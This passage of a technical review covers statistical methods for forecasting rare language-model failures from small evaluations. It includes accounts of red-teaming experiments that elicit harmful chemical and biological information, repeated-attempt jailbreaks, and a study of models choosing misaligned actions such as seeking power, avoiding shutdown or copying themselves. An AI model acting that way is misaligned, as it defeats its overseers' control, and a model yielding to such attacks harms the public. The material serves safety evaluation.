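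How far engression can extrapolate depends on the size of the noise. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if the noise never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, engression recovers the median up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ past the data, but a higher quantile $\alpha$ only up to $\eta_{\max} - \eta_\alpha$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the noise. Suppose the noise is uniform between −2 and 2 doublings of context length and the longest test is 64k tokens. The median is then identifiable up to 256k tokens, the 90th percentile up to about 84k, and the 99.9th percentile for fewer than 200 tokens beyond the longest test.

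Unbounded noise removes this limit in theory, but engression then requires the developer to know extremely rare scores at the tested lengths, and estimating those is itself a long extrapolation. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one doubling of context length, the score that one query in a million exceeds at 256k is the score that about one in 140 billion exceeds at 64k.

The assumption fails if the noise enters after the function, as it would if most of the scatter came from an unreliable grader. Shen and Meinshausen analyzed a simple case of this kind, in which the true function is quadratic and the data cover only two values of the predictor. The engression estimate approaches the straight line through the two averages. They call this line a useful fallback, but it is the wrong curve. The assumption also fails if the spread of the noise changes with length, or if $g$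 changes direction near the edge of the data. A developer can check whether the quantile curves are horizontally shifted copies of one another inside the tested range, but not whether they remain so outside it.

With several covariates, the noise and the response can depend on combinations of them, so the simple sideways comparison no longer works. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) examines how to forecast outcomes for combinations of covariates from data that vary only one covariate at a time. A developer would have such data after testing long contexts with few tool calls and short contexts with many. Each covariate still has to stay within the range already tested for it alone, so the approach can't forecast failures in contexts longer than the longest one tested.

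### A nearly straight line on a different scale

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, rescale the data to make the relation between predictor and response simple near the edge of the data. They replace each value of either variable with its rank in that variable's overall distribution, then convert the ranks to a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. A value above the median becomes $-\ln(2p)$, where $p$ is the share of the data that exceeds it. Each tenfold drop in $p$ therefore adds 2.3 to the rescaled value, whatever the original units.

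Write $X^*$ and $Y^*$ for the transformed variables. The assumption is that for large $x^*$,

$$\operatorname{median}(Y^* \mid X^* = x^*) = a x^* + b\,(x^*)^{\beta} + r(x^*),$$

with $a$ between −1 and 1, $\beta$ at least 0 and less than 1, and a remainder $r$ that shrinks to zero. To see why the relation might be nearly straight, suppose the score is an increasing function of context length with no noise. Each query then has the same rank in both variables, so $Y^* = X^*$ exactly, however curved the original function was. Buriticá and Engelke prove that the approximation survives many kinds of noise, including noise added to the predictor as in engression.

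To forecast at a new length $x$, the method converts $x$ to the Laplace scale, follows the line and converts back:

$$\tilde m(x) = \tilde Q_Y\!\left(F_L\!\left(a\tilde x^* + b\,(\tilde x^*)^{\beta}\right)\right).$$

Here $F_L$ is the Laplace distribution function, and $\tilde Q_Y$ gives the score at any rank. Both conversions use a generalized Pareto tail where data are scarce. In practice, Buriticá and Engelke set $\beta$ to zero and fit a straight line, because there are too few extreme observations to estimate $\beta$ reliably.

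Suppose a sample of 1,000 queries from real traffic includes 50 longer than 64k, and the fitted tail implies that one query in 6,400 is longer than 1,024k. A length of 1,024k is 8.07 on the Laplace scale. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, one in 6,400 of all queries scores above the median score at that length. If $a = 0.5$ instead, one in 113 does.

How far the method can go depends on the sample. Buriticá and Engelke fit the line to the $k$ largest predictor values out of $n$, and prove that the relative error of the median vanishes as the threshold rises, provided the ratio

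$$\frac{k/n}{P(X > x)}$$

stays bounded at the farthest target. In the example the ratio is 320. The theorem doesn't settle whether 320 is acceptable with 1,000 queries, because it describes a limit. Further conditions on how quickly the two tails approach their generalized Pareto form allow longer distances, and for some heavy-tailed distributions there is no limit at all.

The theorem also requires both variables to be unbounded, but a context window has a maximum length. A failure score equal to a probability is bounded too, although taking log-odds removes the bound. The approximation can break down if the noise has a much heavier tail than the part of the score that depends on length. Before these conditions matter, there is a practical problem: the transformation needs a distribution of context lengths. A developer who ran 250 queries at each of 8k, 16k, 32k and 64k tokens chose that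 distribution, and it doesn't provide a rank for a million tokens.

### When only the direction matters

Deployment may push several covariates past their tested values together, such as context length, the number of tool calls and running time. Put them on a common scale and treat them as a vector $X$, with a size $\|X\|$ and a direction $\theta = X/\|X\|$. Regular variation in the covariates means, roughly, that the rescaled vector and the score $Y$ settle into a joint limit as the size grows:

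$$\left(X/t,\; Y\right) \text{ given } \|X\| \ge t \;\longrightarrow\; (X_\infty, Y_\infty) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

In the limit, the size is independent of both the direction and the score, so every quantile of the score depends only on the direction. If a request is large enough, doubling its context, tool calls and running time barely changes its distribution of scores. The developer can therefore learn how scores depend on direction from the $k$ largest vectors in the sample and apply the result to larger ones.

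This assumption is much stronger for one covariate than for several. Context length can't be negative, so if it is the only covariate, there is only one direction and the function of direction is a constant. The model then predicts that the score distribution stops changing beyond some length, as a random forest would. A developer can allow for growth by dividing the score by the size of the covariate vector before fitting, but the predicted score then grows in proportion to that size, measured on whatever scale the developer chose.

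Engelke and colleagues describe earlier methods of this type, which forecast the conditional mean of a bounded response. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin, June 2026) extends the approach to quantiles and to responses with no upper limit. It replaces squared error with a loss that penalizes forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. For the 90th percentile, the penalty for a forecast that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The sampling error in the paper's bounds shrinks as $k$, the number of large vectors, grows, rather than with the full sample size. A separate bias disappears only as the threshold for "large" rises.

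They tested the method on river flows at 31 stations in the upper Danube basin, predicting only the median flow at one station when flows elsewhere were unusually high. Their plots suggested that the forecast's assumptions might not strictly hold, because the flow at the target station became negligible relative to the largest flow whenever three neighboring stations had little water. They still described the method's performance as robust.

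### A known law and an unchanged mechanism

Reliability engineers often have to estimate how long a component will last when it rarely fails under normal use. In accelerated life testing, they run it under harsher conditions, where failures come quickly, and use a physical law to work back to normal conditions. For failures driven by heat, the usual choice is the Arrhenius relation, which chemists use for reaction rates. If $T$ is the absolute temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E_a$ is the activation energy of the process that causes the failure, then

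$$\text{rate}(T) = A\,e^{-E_a/(k_B T)}, \qquad \frac{\text{rate}(T_{\text{test}})}{\text{rate}(T_{\text{use}})} = \exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right].$$

With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a component ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so a 1,000-hour test at 125 °C is equivalent to almost nine years of use at 55 °C. If the activation energy is really 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is 22 and the same test is equivalent to about two and a half years.

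The Arrhenius law can give a point forecast far from the test temperature, but only if the same mechanism causes the failures throughout. A minor mechanism at the test temperature can become the main one in use. Suppose that at 125 °C a process with an activation energy of 1.0 electronvolts (eV) causes 20 failures for every one caused by a 0.3 eV process. Cooling to 55 °C slows the 1.0 eV process by a factor of about 500 and the 0.3 eV process by a factor of only 6.5. At 55 °C, the 0.3 eV process therefore causes almost four times as many failures as the 1.0 eV process. An engineer who attributed all the test failures to the 1.0 eV process would underestimate the failure rate in use by a factor of 4.6.

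Manufacturers in the United States rated plastic gas pipe by holding samples under high internal pressure until they failed, then extending a straight line through the results, on logarithmic axes, to 100,000 hours. The samples failed in a ductile way, stretching before they burst. Under the lower stress of ordinary service, some pipe instead developed slow cracks with little visible stretching, and its strength fell faster than the line predicted. In *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998), the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the rating procedure may have overrated much of the gas pipe made from the 1960s through the early 1980s.

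Language models have no accepted equivalent of the Arrhenius relation for context length. A developer could still test the model at context lengths beyond those planned for release, where failures might be more frequent and easier to count, and extrapolate back to shorter ones. The pipe case suggests also recording how the model fails at each length, because a count that combines two types of failure can follow a smooth trend until one of them becomes dominant.

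### From typical scores to rare failures

Apart from the physical law, these methods have mostly been developed for means, medians and moderate quantiles, and an accurate forecast of any of these is little help in predicting rare failures. Suppose a method forecast the 99th percentile of the score at 1,024k exactly, and that value was below the threshold for a serious failure. The failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1 percent, or up to 100,000 failures in ten million queries. Relative accuracy in the score, as in Buriticá and Engelke's theorem, also doesn't guarantee relative accuracy in probabilities. On an exponential tail with a scale of 1, a 10 percent error in a score of 20 changes the probability of exceeding it by a factor of about seven.

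Derivative bounds are the easiest of the methods to adapt, because Pfister and Bühlmann's argument applies to any smooth function of the covariate. A developer could apply it to the tail parameters. In the earlier example, the tail fitted at 64k had an exceedance rate of 5.2 percent, a scale of 1.35 and a shape of zero. If each further doubling adds between 0 and 0.4 to the log-odds of an exceedance and between 0 and 0.2 to the log scale, the rate of serious failures at 1,024k lies between 32 and about 7,700 per million. This also assumes that the shape stays at zero, and Pfister and Bühlmann's own tests on real data went no further into the tail than the 10th and 90th percentiles.

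It also matters whether a covariate's value is drawn at random or chosen. Leroux and colleagues assume that the gap between the true quantile and its limiting form vanishes on average over randomly drawn large vectors. If few of the large vectors in the sample are near the one length a developer plans to release, this average can be small even when the forecast is badly wrong at that length. Buriticá and Engelke's guarantee does apply at a chosen point, but their method still needs a natural distribution of lengths in which to rank that point.

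A sample of real traffic would supply that distribution, but it introduces a different error. Long contexts may come mostly from particular uses, such as coding sessions. If coding requests fail more often at any length, the failure rate in traffic will rise with length even if lengthening a given request has no effect. Pfister and Bühlmann separate the two by treating length as a variable $T$ that someone sets, and recording the other relevant features of the request, $W$. The average score at a chosen length $t$ is then

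$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid T = t,\, W\,]\,\big],$$

where the outer average runs over the mix of requests that the developer expects. This works if $W$ includes everything that affects both the length of a request and its score. Beyond the longest length in the data, the inner average still needs one of the assumptions above. A developer who assigns lengths at random, by placing the same requests after different amounts of earlier text, doesn't need to record $W$ to separate the effect of length, but the result then depends on how closely that text resembles real use.

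## From a small evaluation to a large number of queries

When only the number of queries changes, the developer has only one tail to extend but may have to extend it far, for example from 1,000 test queries to the worst query in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set out the straight-line method for doing this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and tested it on several Claude models.

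### Scoring queries that never failed

A language model samples its output at random, so it can refuse a query 9,999 times and answer it on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the probability that a single sampled output shows the target behavior. $p$ serves as the failure score because it distinguishes a query that fails once in ten thousand attempts from one that fails once in a billion, although both would almost certainly pass a single test.

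Estimating it by sampling takes many samples, because a thousand are too few to measure a probability of one in a million. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues instead wrote one harmful answer in advance and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that text, which takes a single pass through the model. In others, they computed the probability of one revealing keyword within that answer. Both are proxies, since a model may be unlikely to produce one particular sentence and still be likely to give the same information in other words.

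Angell and colleagues describe these hand-written answers as a limitation and propose a method that avoids them. They draw outputs from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each output by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it than the altered one. On their benchmarks, this method matched brute-force estimates of the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

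Jones and colleagues then convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.63 for a probability of $10^{-6}$, 0.37 for 0.5, and 4.60 for 0.99. A line drawn through such scores can therefore be extended indefinitely without forecasting a probability above 1.

### The line through the ten highest scores

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. With $m$ evaluation queries, the method estimates this share at the $i$-th highest score as $i/(m+1)$, so the highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a line by least squares:

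$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

To forecast for a deployment of $n$ queries, let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so

$$-\ln n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

The corresponding equation in the paper has $\ln n - b$ where it should have $\ln n + b$. The line before it is correct, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the formula with the right sign. Undoing the transform gives the elicitation probability $p_n$ that one query in $n$ exceeds:

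$$-\ln p_n = e^{-Q(n)} = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, $-\ln p_n$ falls as a power of $n$, and each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides it by the same factor.

Suppose the top 1 percent of evaluation queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1 percent have at least $10^{-4}$. At these two thresholds, $-\ln p$ is 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is $13.8/9.2 = 1.5$.

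| One query in | $-\ln p_n$ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

Here $a$ is −5.68 and $b$ is −19.5. Using the sign printed in the paper would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7 percent to 99.6 percent.

Even if the line in the example were correct, it could not predict the highest elicitation probability among a million queries exactly, because chance determines which queries arrive. That probability would fall between 3 and 24 percent in 95 percent of deployments.

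### Which part is a theorem

In terms of the generalized Pareto distribution, the method fixes the shape parameter of the score's tail at zero and estimates only the scale, $-1/a$. Extreme value theory allows a shape of zero but doesn't require it. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which is for maxima what the limit theorem is for exceedances, allows three families of limiting distribution. The Gumbel family has a shape of zero, and the other two have positive and negative shapes.

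Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel family by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, in which the logarithm of a model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of training compute grows. The loss is itself $-\ln$ of a probability. Drawing more queries and keeping the one with the highest elicitation probability is a little like optimizing for longer, so $-\ln$ of the highest probability might also fall as a power of the number of queries. This analogy is a reason to try the straight-line fit, but random draws from a set of queries are not training steps, and the theorem does not connect the two.

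The Gumbel family doesn't guarantee a straight line at the distances that matter, either. Normally distributed scores belong to it, yet their log survival curve keeps bending downward, and the theorem only promises that it looks straighter over a fixed range as the threshold rises. All four tails in the next table pass exactly through the two measured points of the example. (The generalized Pareto tails start at the one-in-100 score.)

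| Tail of the scores | One query in 100,000 | One query in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto, shape −0.2 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Normal | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Straight line (shape 0) | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Generalized Pareto, shape 0.2 | 17% | 71% |

### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three quantities.

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ deployment queries. The forecast is $p_n$.
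- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The forecast is $1/n'$, where $n'$ is the number of queries at which the line reaches $\tau$.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$. To forecast it, they simulate deployments, drawing ordinary queries from the evaluation scores and the rarest ones from the line.

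Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a failure. In the example, the worst of a million queries has an elicitation probability of about 6.5 percent, and only one query in 2.4 billion would reach 50 percent. But small probabilities add up over many queries. Of the million queries, the top 1 percent alone would produce an average of 1.3 failures, so the aggregate risk is at least 73 percent. Jones and colleagues observed the same effect in their experiments.

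### The misuse experiments

The misuse experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers split the queries into small evaluation sets and separate, much larger deployment sets, then made a forecast from each evaluation set and checked it against the deployment set. For worst-query risk, the evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and the deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

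As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which assumes that $-\ln p$ is log-normal. The next table gives average log errors for both methods, including results from the later experiments on misaligned actions. The log error is the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

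| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (1,000 evaluation queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

So for worst-query risk in the misuse tests, the line was typically off by a factor of about 50 and the baseline by a factor of about 250. The line has a clear advantage only when the evaluation is reasonably large. With 100 evaluation queries its average error was 2.0, against 2.4 for the baseline, and with 1,000 it was 1.3 against 2.3. The line was too low in 34 percent of forecasts and the baseline in 72 percent. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

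Jones and colleagues also report two figures for how often forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. In the misuse experiments, 72 percent of worst-query risk forecasts did. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86 percent, which Anthropic used in its public summary. The evaluation sizes listed for the main experiments do not include 900, so the higher figure seems to describe a more favorable case than the average.

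The forecasts outside the factor of ten were often very wrong. If the 72 percent figure and the average log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the 72 percent with a log error of at most 1 contributed at most 0.72 to that average, so the remaining 28 percent missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. If the 72 percent refers only to evaluations of 1,000 queries, the others still missed by at least two orders of magnitude on average. In absolute terms, the errors were below 0.02, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny.

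The baseline did worst at forecasting behavior frequency. For these forecasts, the researchers used keyword probabilities and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and made forecasts only when almost no evaluation query passed the threshold. A modest error in the scores becomes a large error in frequency. In the worked example, shifting the line by 0.4 changes the forecast frequency tenfold. The baseline's error also grew with more evaluation data, from 3.3 at 100 queries to 4.0 at 1,000, presumably because fitting ordinary queries better did not correct its errors in the tail.

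The aggregate-risk tests used up to 500,000 queries, but the researchers drew them with replacement from the same 100,000. The largest deployments therefore contained repeats and no rarer queries than the smaller ones.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku to see whether the line depended on using one fixed answer. They sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The average log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst evaluation query would remain the worst. The high scores again lay roughly along lines for many of the substances, but not all. Keyword counts are better evidence about real misuse than the probability of an exact sentence, but a keyword can appear in a harmless answer, and the largest deployment was only 10,000 queries.

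The log-normal baseline is easy to beat because it describes the bulk of the queries and extrapolates from there. Beating it shows that the highest scores help predict still higher ones, but not that a straight line is the best curve to draw through them. The paper does not compare the line with a generalized Pareto fit in which the shape can vary.

### The misaligned-action experiments

Jones and colleagues also asked whether some harmless-looking instructions might lead a model to act against its developer's interests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The same model answered two-choice questions under each prompt. One option in each question was a misaligned action: seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. The elicitation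 probability was the model's probability of choosing that option, which the researchers could compute exactly.

The line's average absolute error for worst-query risk was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful to a developer when no evaluation prompt has yet produced a probability above 0.5. In those cases the errors were closer, at 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined answers over random sets of ten questions, the two methods had similar errors, but the line's forecasts were too low in 22 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for the baseline.

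These log errors are far smaller than those for misuse, but the two are hard to compare. The probability that a model picks one of two options is often already large, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

### How much ten points can support

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten scores is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation. Averaging forecasts over many evaluation sets reduced the log error for behavior frequency in the misuse tests from 0.8 to 0.4, but a developer normally has only one set.

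Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how large this noise is when every assumption of the method holds. They measured the error in units of the scale $-1/a$, the amount the score rises when queries become about 2.7 times rarer. For a deployment about 20 times the size of the evaluation, the root-mean-square error is 3.2 units. In the worked example, one unit is 0.176, and the line's forecast for the worst of 20,000 queries is 0.4 percent. An error of 3.2 units would move that forecast down to 0.007 percent or up to 4.6 percent. A better method using the same ten scores could at most halve the mean squared error.

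The forecasts are also biased upward. The method places the highest evaluation score at a rarity of one in $m+1$, but on average, measured on a log scale, the highest score is rarer than that, so the line rises too quickly. The method also fits log survival to the scores and then inverts the line, which makes it steeper than fitting the scores to log survival would. When the tail is perfectly straight and the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation, the average forecast equals the expected maximum for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. In the example, averaging the forecast scores would give about 6 percent at 100,000 queries, when the true value is 1.7 percent.

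This probably explains part of the low share of underestimates. It also fits what Jones and colleagues saw in an experiment on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They used forecasts to decide which of two models should write the attacks on a fixed budget, and noticed that the forecasts were slightly too high, especially when they extrapolated further. The decisions were right 63 percent of the time, against 54 percent for always picking the option that won more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

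Schwarzer and Niekum advise developers against relying on a forecast's upward bias as a safety margin, because the size of the bias depends on the number of points, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. They derive corrections that remove the bias on a straight tail, and the developer can then add a margin deliberately.

Fitting the curve to more points reduces the noise but includes less extreme queries, where the slope may be different. When Schwarzer and Niekum scored chatbot replies by how improbable they were under the model, fitting 500 points instead of 10 increased the average error from 1.1 units to 6.7.

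### Kinds of query that the evaluation missed

A better-fitted line doesn't help if the worst deployment queries are of a kind that the evaluation never included. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of queries belongs to such a kind. The probability that the evaluation contains none of them and the deployment contains at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right] \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(1-e^{-n\varepsilon}\right).$$

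If an evaluation has 1,000 queries and deployment has 100,000, a kind of query that makes up between one in 10,000 and one in 38,000 queries has about a 90 percent or greater chance of appearing in deployment but not in the evaluation. With a billion deployment queries, the same is true of kinds as rare as one in 400 million. A larger deployment therefore includes many more kinds of query that the evaluation had almost no chance of finding.

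Suppose that one query in 20,000 in the worked example uses a trick that gives it an elicitation probability of 50 percent. An evaluation of 1,000 queries will miss the trick 95 percent of the time. When it does, the ten highest scores lie along the original line, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is 1.7 percent. But the deployment will contain about five such queries, so the true worst-query risk is 50 percent. On a plot of log survival against score, the points follow the line down to one in 20,000 and then jump far to the right.

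The forecast is still wrong even when the 1,000 queries include one that uses the trick. If the other nine top scores stay the same, that query tilts the least-squares line so far that the forecast for 100,000 queries becomes 99.9 percent. The developer gets a forecast of 1.7 percent or 99.9 percent depending on whether a single query happened to be in the sample, and neither is close to 50 percent.

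Letting the shape of the tail vary wouldn't help in the more common case, where a rare kind of query is missing from the data. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto fit can correct for a curved tail but provides no information about such queries. Calibrating the forecast against past errors wouldn't help either, unless the ordinary queries somehow reveal whether a rare kind exists.

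The original experiments may have been unusually favorable to the method in this respect. In the main misuse tests, one model working from one set of instructions wrote all the queries about a given substance, so they were probably more alike than real users' messages. On real messages, the line was too low for all eleven open-weight models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. Schwarzer and Niekum did not repeat the original misuse experiment because that would have required releasing potentially dangerous material.

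Their other tests on real messages show that the forecasts can be too high or too low. They took about 121,000 messages that moderators or automated filters had flagged, and scored each by the probability that a small Qwen model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They then forecast the highest probability in deployments ten times the size of the evaluation.

| Evaluation size | Average error, in units of the scale | Equivalent error in deployment size |
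|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 13 times too small |
| 5,000 | +0.35 | 1.4 times too large |
| 25,000 | +3.4 | 29 times too large |

The last column converts each error as if the tail were straight. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the overestimates arise because such scores approach a ceiling that the evaluation doesn't reach. At the largest size, the cause may simply be repeated messages. A deployment of 250,000 draws from 121,000 messages must contain repeats, which limit how high its maximum can go. A good result at one evaluation size was not repeated with an evaluation five times larger.

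### From three orders of magnitude to six

Jones and colleagues say their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their evaluations. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude. They reply that nobody can build a test set of billions of queries to check such a forecast, and that reaching that scale requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. The first point is fair, but the second is too optimistic, because the bias, the effect of curvature and the range of rare kinds of query that can appear all grow with the length of the extrapolation. For future work, they more cautiously suggest testing which family of extreme value distributions fits each data set, modeling whether the evaluation has reached the tail, and attaching uncertainty estimates to the forecasts.

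Angell and colleagues also predicted worst-query risk for unseen queries. They took 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times, and used a random 30 percent of the results to predict the other 70 percent. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, and versions of the same request could appear in both. They predicted from the observed distribution of probabilities, without fitting a line. Their predictions agreed well with the results, which supports their probability estimates but does not test extrapolation to a much larger number of queries.

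A developer can also sample the tail instead of extrapolating it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with a random set of prompts and keep the fraction that produces the most severe responses. They then generate variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as severe as the mildest one kept, and repeat the process until some responses reach the target severity. The estimated probability of reaching the target is the product of the fractions kept at each stage and the fraction of the final set that reaches it. If the developer keeps a tenth of the prompts three times and 30 percent of the final set reaches the target, the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10,000.

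Eshra and colleagues applied this to excessively long and repetitive responses, using as few as 200 evaluations, and did not have to assume that the tail is straight. But their prompts were artificial strings generated from another model's vocabulary, and they describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that methods of this type work by provoking many failures, which could be harmful even during a test if the behavior is dangerous enough.

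Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line fits it. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and penalize the model for errors in the forecast. In their password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On real toxic messages, an early attempt left the models producing mostly asterisks, but a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. The training needs scores for deployment-sized sets of queries, so it can't reveal a kind of query that those sets lack.

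### If the mix of queries changes

Jones and colleagues assume throughout that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past traffic or a small trial release will be representative for many risks, but they accept that attackers may adapt and people may find new uses for a model.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that if high-scoring queries are at most $\rho$ times as common after release as in the test, a developer can compensate by reading the line at $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. In the worked example, allowing for a tenfold increase raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7 to 6.5 percent. This adjustment does not correct errors in the line itself, and no value of $\rho$ is large enough to account for a kind of high-scoring query that the test distribution excludes entirely.

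Jones and colleagues also propose continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and refitting the line as traffic arrives. The forecast would then use a larger, more current sample and would not have to extrapolate as far. The fit would eventually include new kinds of queries, but only after users had begun to send them.

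## From a few attempts per query to many

A user who gets a refusal can send the same request again, and a script can send it thousands of times. A query that produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts may produce one on the 5,000th. The developer therefore has to forecast how many queries in a fixed set will eventually produce a harmful answer.

The success rate at $N$ is the share of queries on which at least one of $N$ independent attempts produces the target behavior. The success is the attacker's, so a high rate is bad for the developer. If each attempt on a query succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging over queries, with $f(p)$ as the density of $p$, gives the share of queries that survive all $N$ attempts:

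$$S(N) = 1 - \text{success rate at } N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp.$$

If each attempt randomly varies the query as well as sampling a new output, $p$ is the elicitation probability averaged over the variations.

A query with $p$ = 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of producing no failure in 100 attempts, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of producing none in 1,000. A query with $p$ = 0.01 percent has a 90 percent chance of producing no failure in 1,000 attempts and a 37 percent chance of producing none in 10,000. Growth in the success rate around $N$ attempts therefore comes mainly from queries with $p$ near $1/N$. Once most queries have failed, these queries are at the lower end of the distribution of $p$. The highest-risk queries, which determine worst-query risk, failed after far fewer attempts.

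If very few queries have failed after $N$ attempts each, the success rate is roughly $N$ times the average $p$, and the highest-risk queries again matter most. Most of the forecasts tested below, however, concern cases where the attempts eventually succeed on most queries.

### How exponential decay averages to a power law

For any single query, the probability that no attempt succeeds falls exponentially with the number of attempts, $N$. Across a set of queries, however, researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of $N$. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the lower end of the distribution of single-attempt success probabilities across queries.

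Suppose that for small $p$ the density is itself a power law, $f(p) \approx C p^{b-1}$ with $b > 0$. When $N$ is large, only small values of $p$ contribute to the surviving share, and for these $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$. Substituting $u = Np$ gives

$$S(N) \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\, C p^{b-1}\,dp = C N^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-u} u^{b-1}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. After $N$ attempts, the survivors are mostly queries with $p$ below about $1/N$. Under the power-law density, the share of such queries shrinks by the same factor, $10^b$, whenever $N$ grows tenfold. With $b = 0.4$, ten times as many attempts leave about 40 percent of the earlier survivors.

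Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild regularity conditions, the average can follow a power law in $N$ only if the density near zero is a power law with the matching exponent. Choosing a curve for the success rate therefore also means making an assumption about queries that have hardly ever failed.

They checked the explanation on records of up to 10,000 attempts per query. For 159 harmful requests, the decline was exponential on each request, while the average followed a power law for six commercial models, with exponents from 0.26 to 0.49. The success rate of a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law allows. At least one attempt succeeded on each of the 159 requests within the budget, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average down.

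These exponents describe the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the surviving share only when few queries survive. On the fitted curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45 percent of queries still survive after 10,000 attempts. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, the surviving share falls with an average exponent of 0.17, although the fitted exponent is 0.26. The surviving share's exponent therefore rises with the number of attempts, even though the fitted exponent is constant. From here on, "exponent" means the exponent of the surviving share.

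### SABER: a Beta distribution and a fixed exponent

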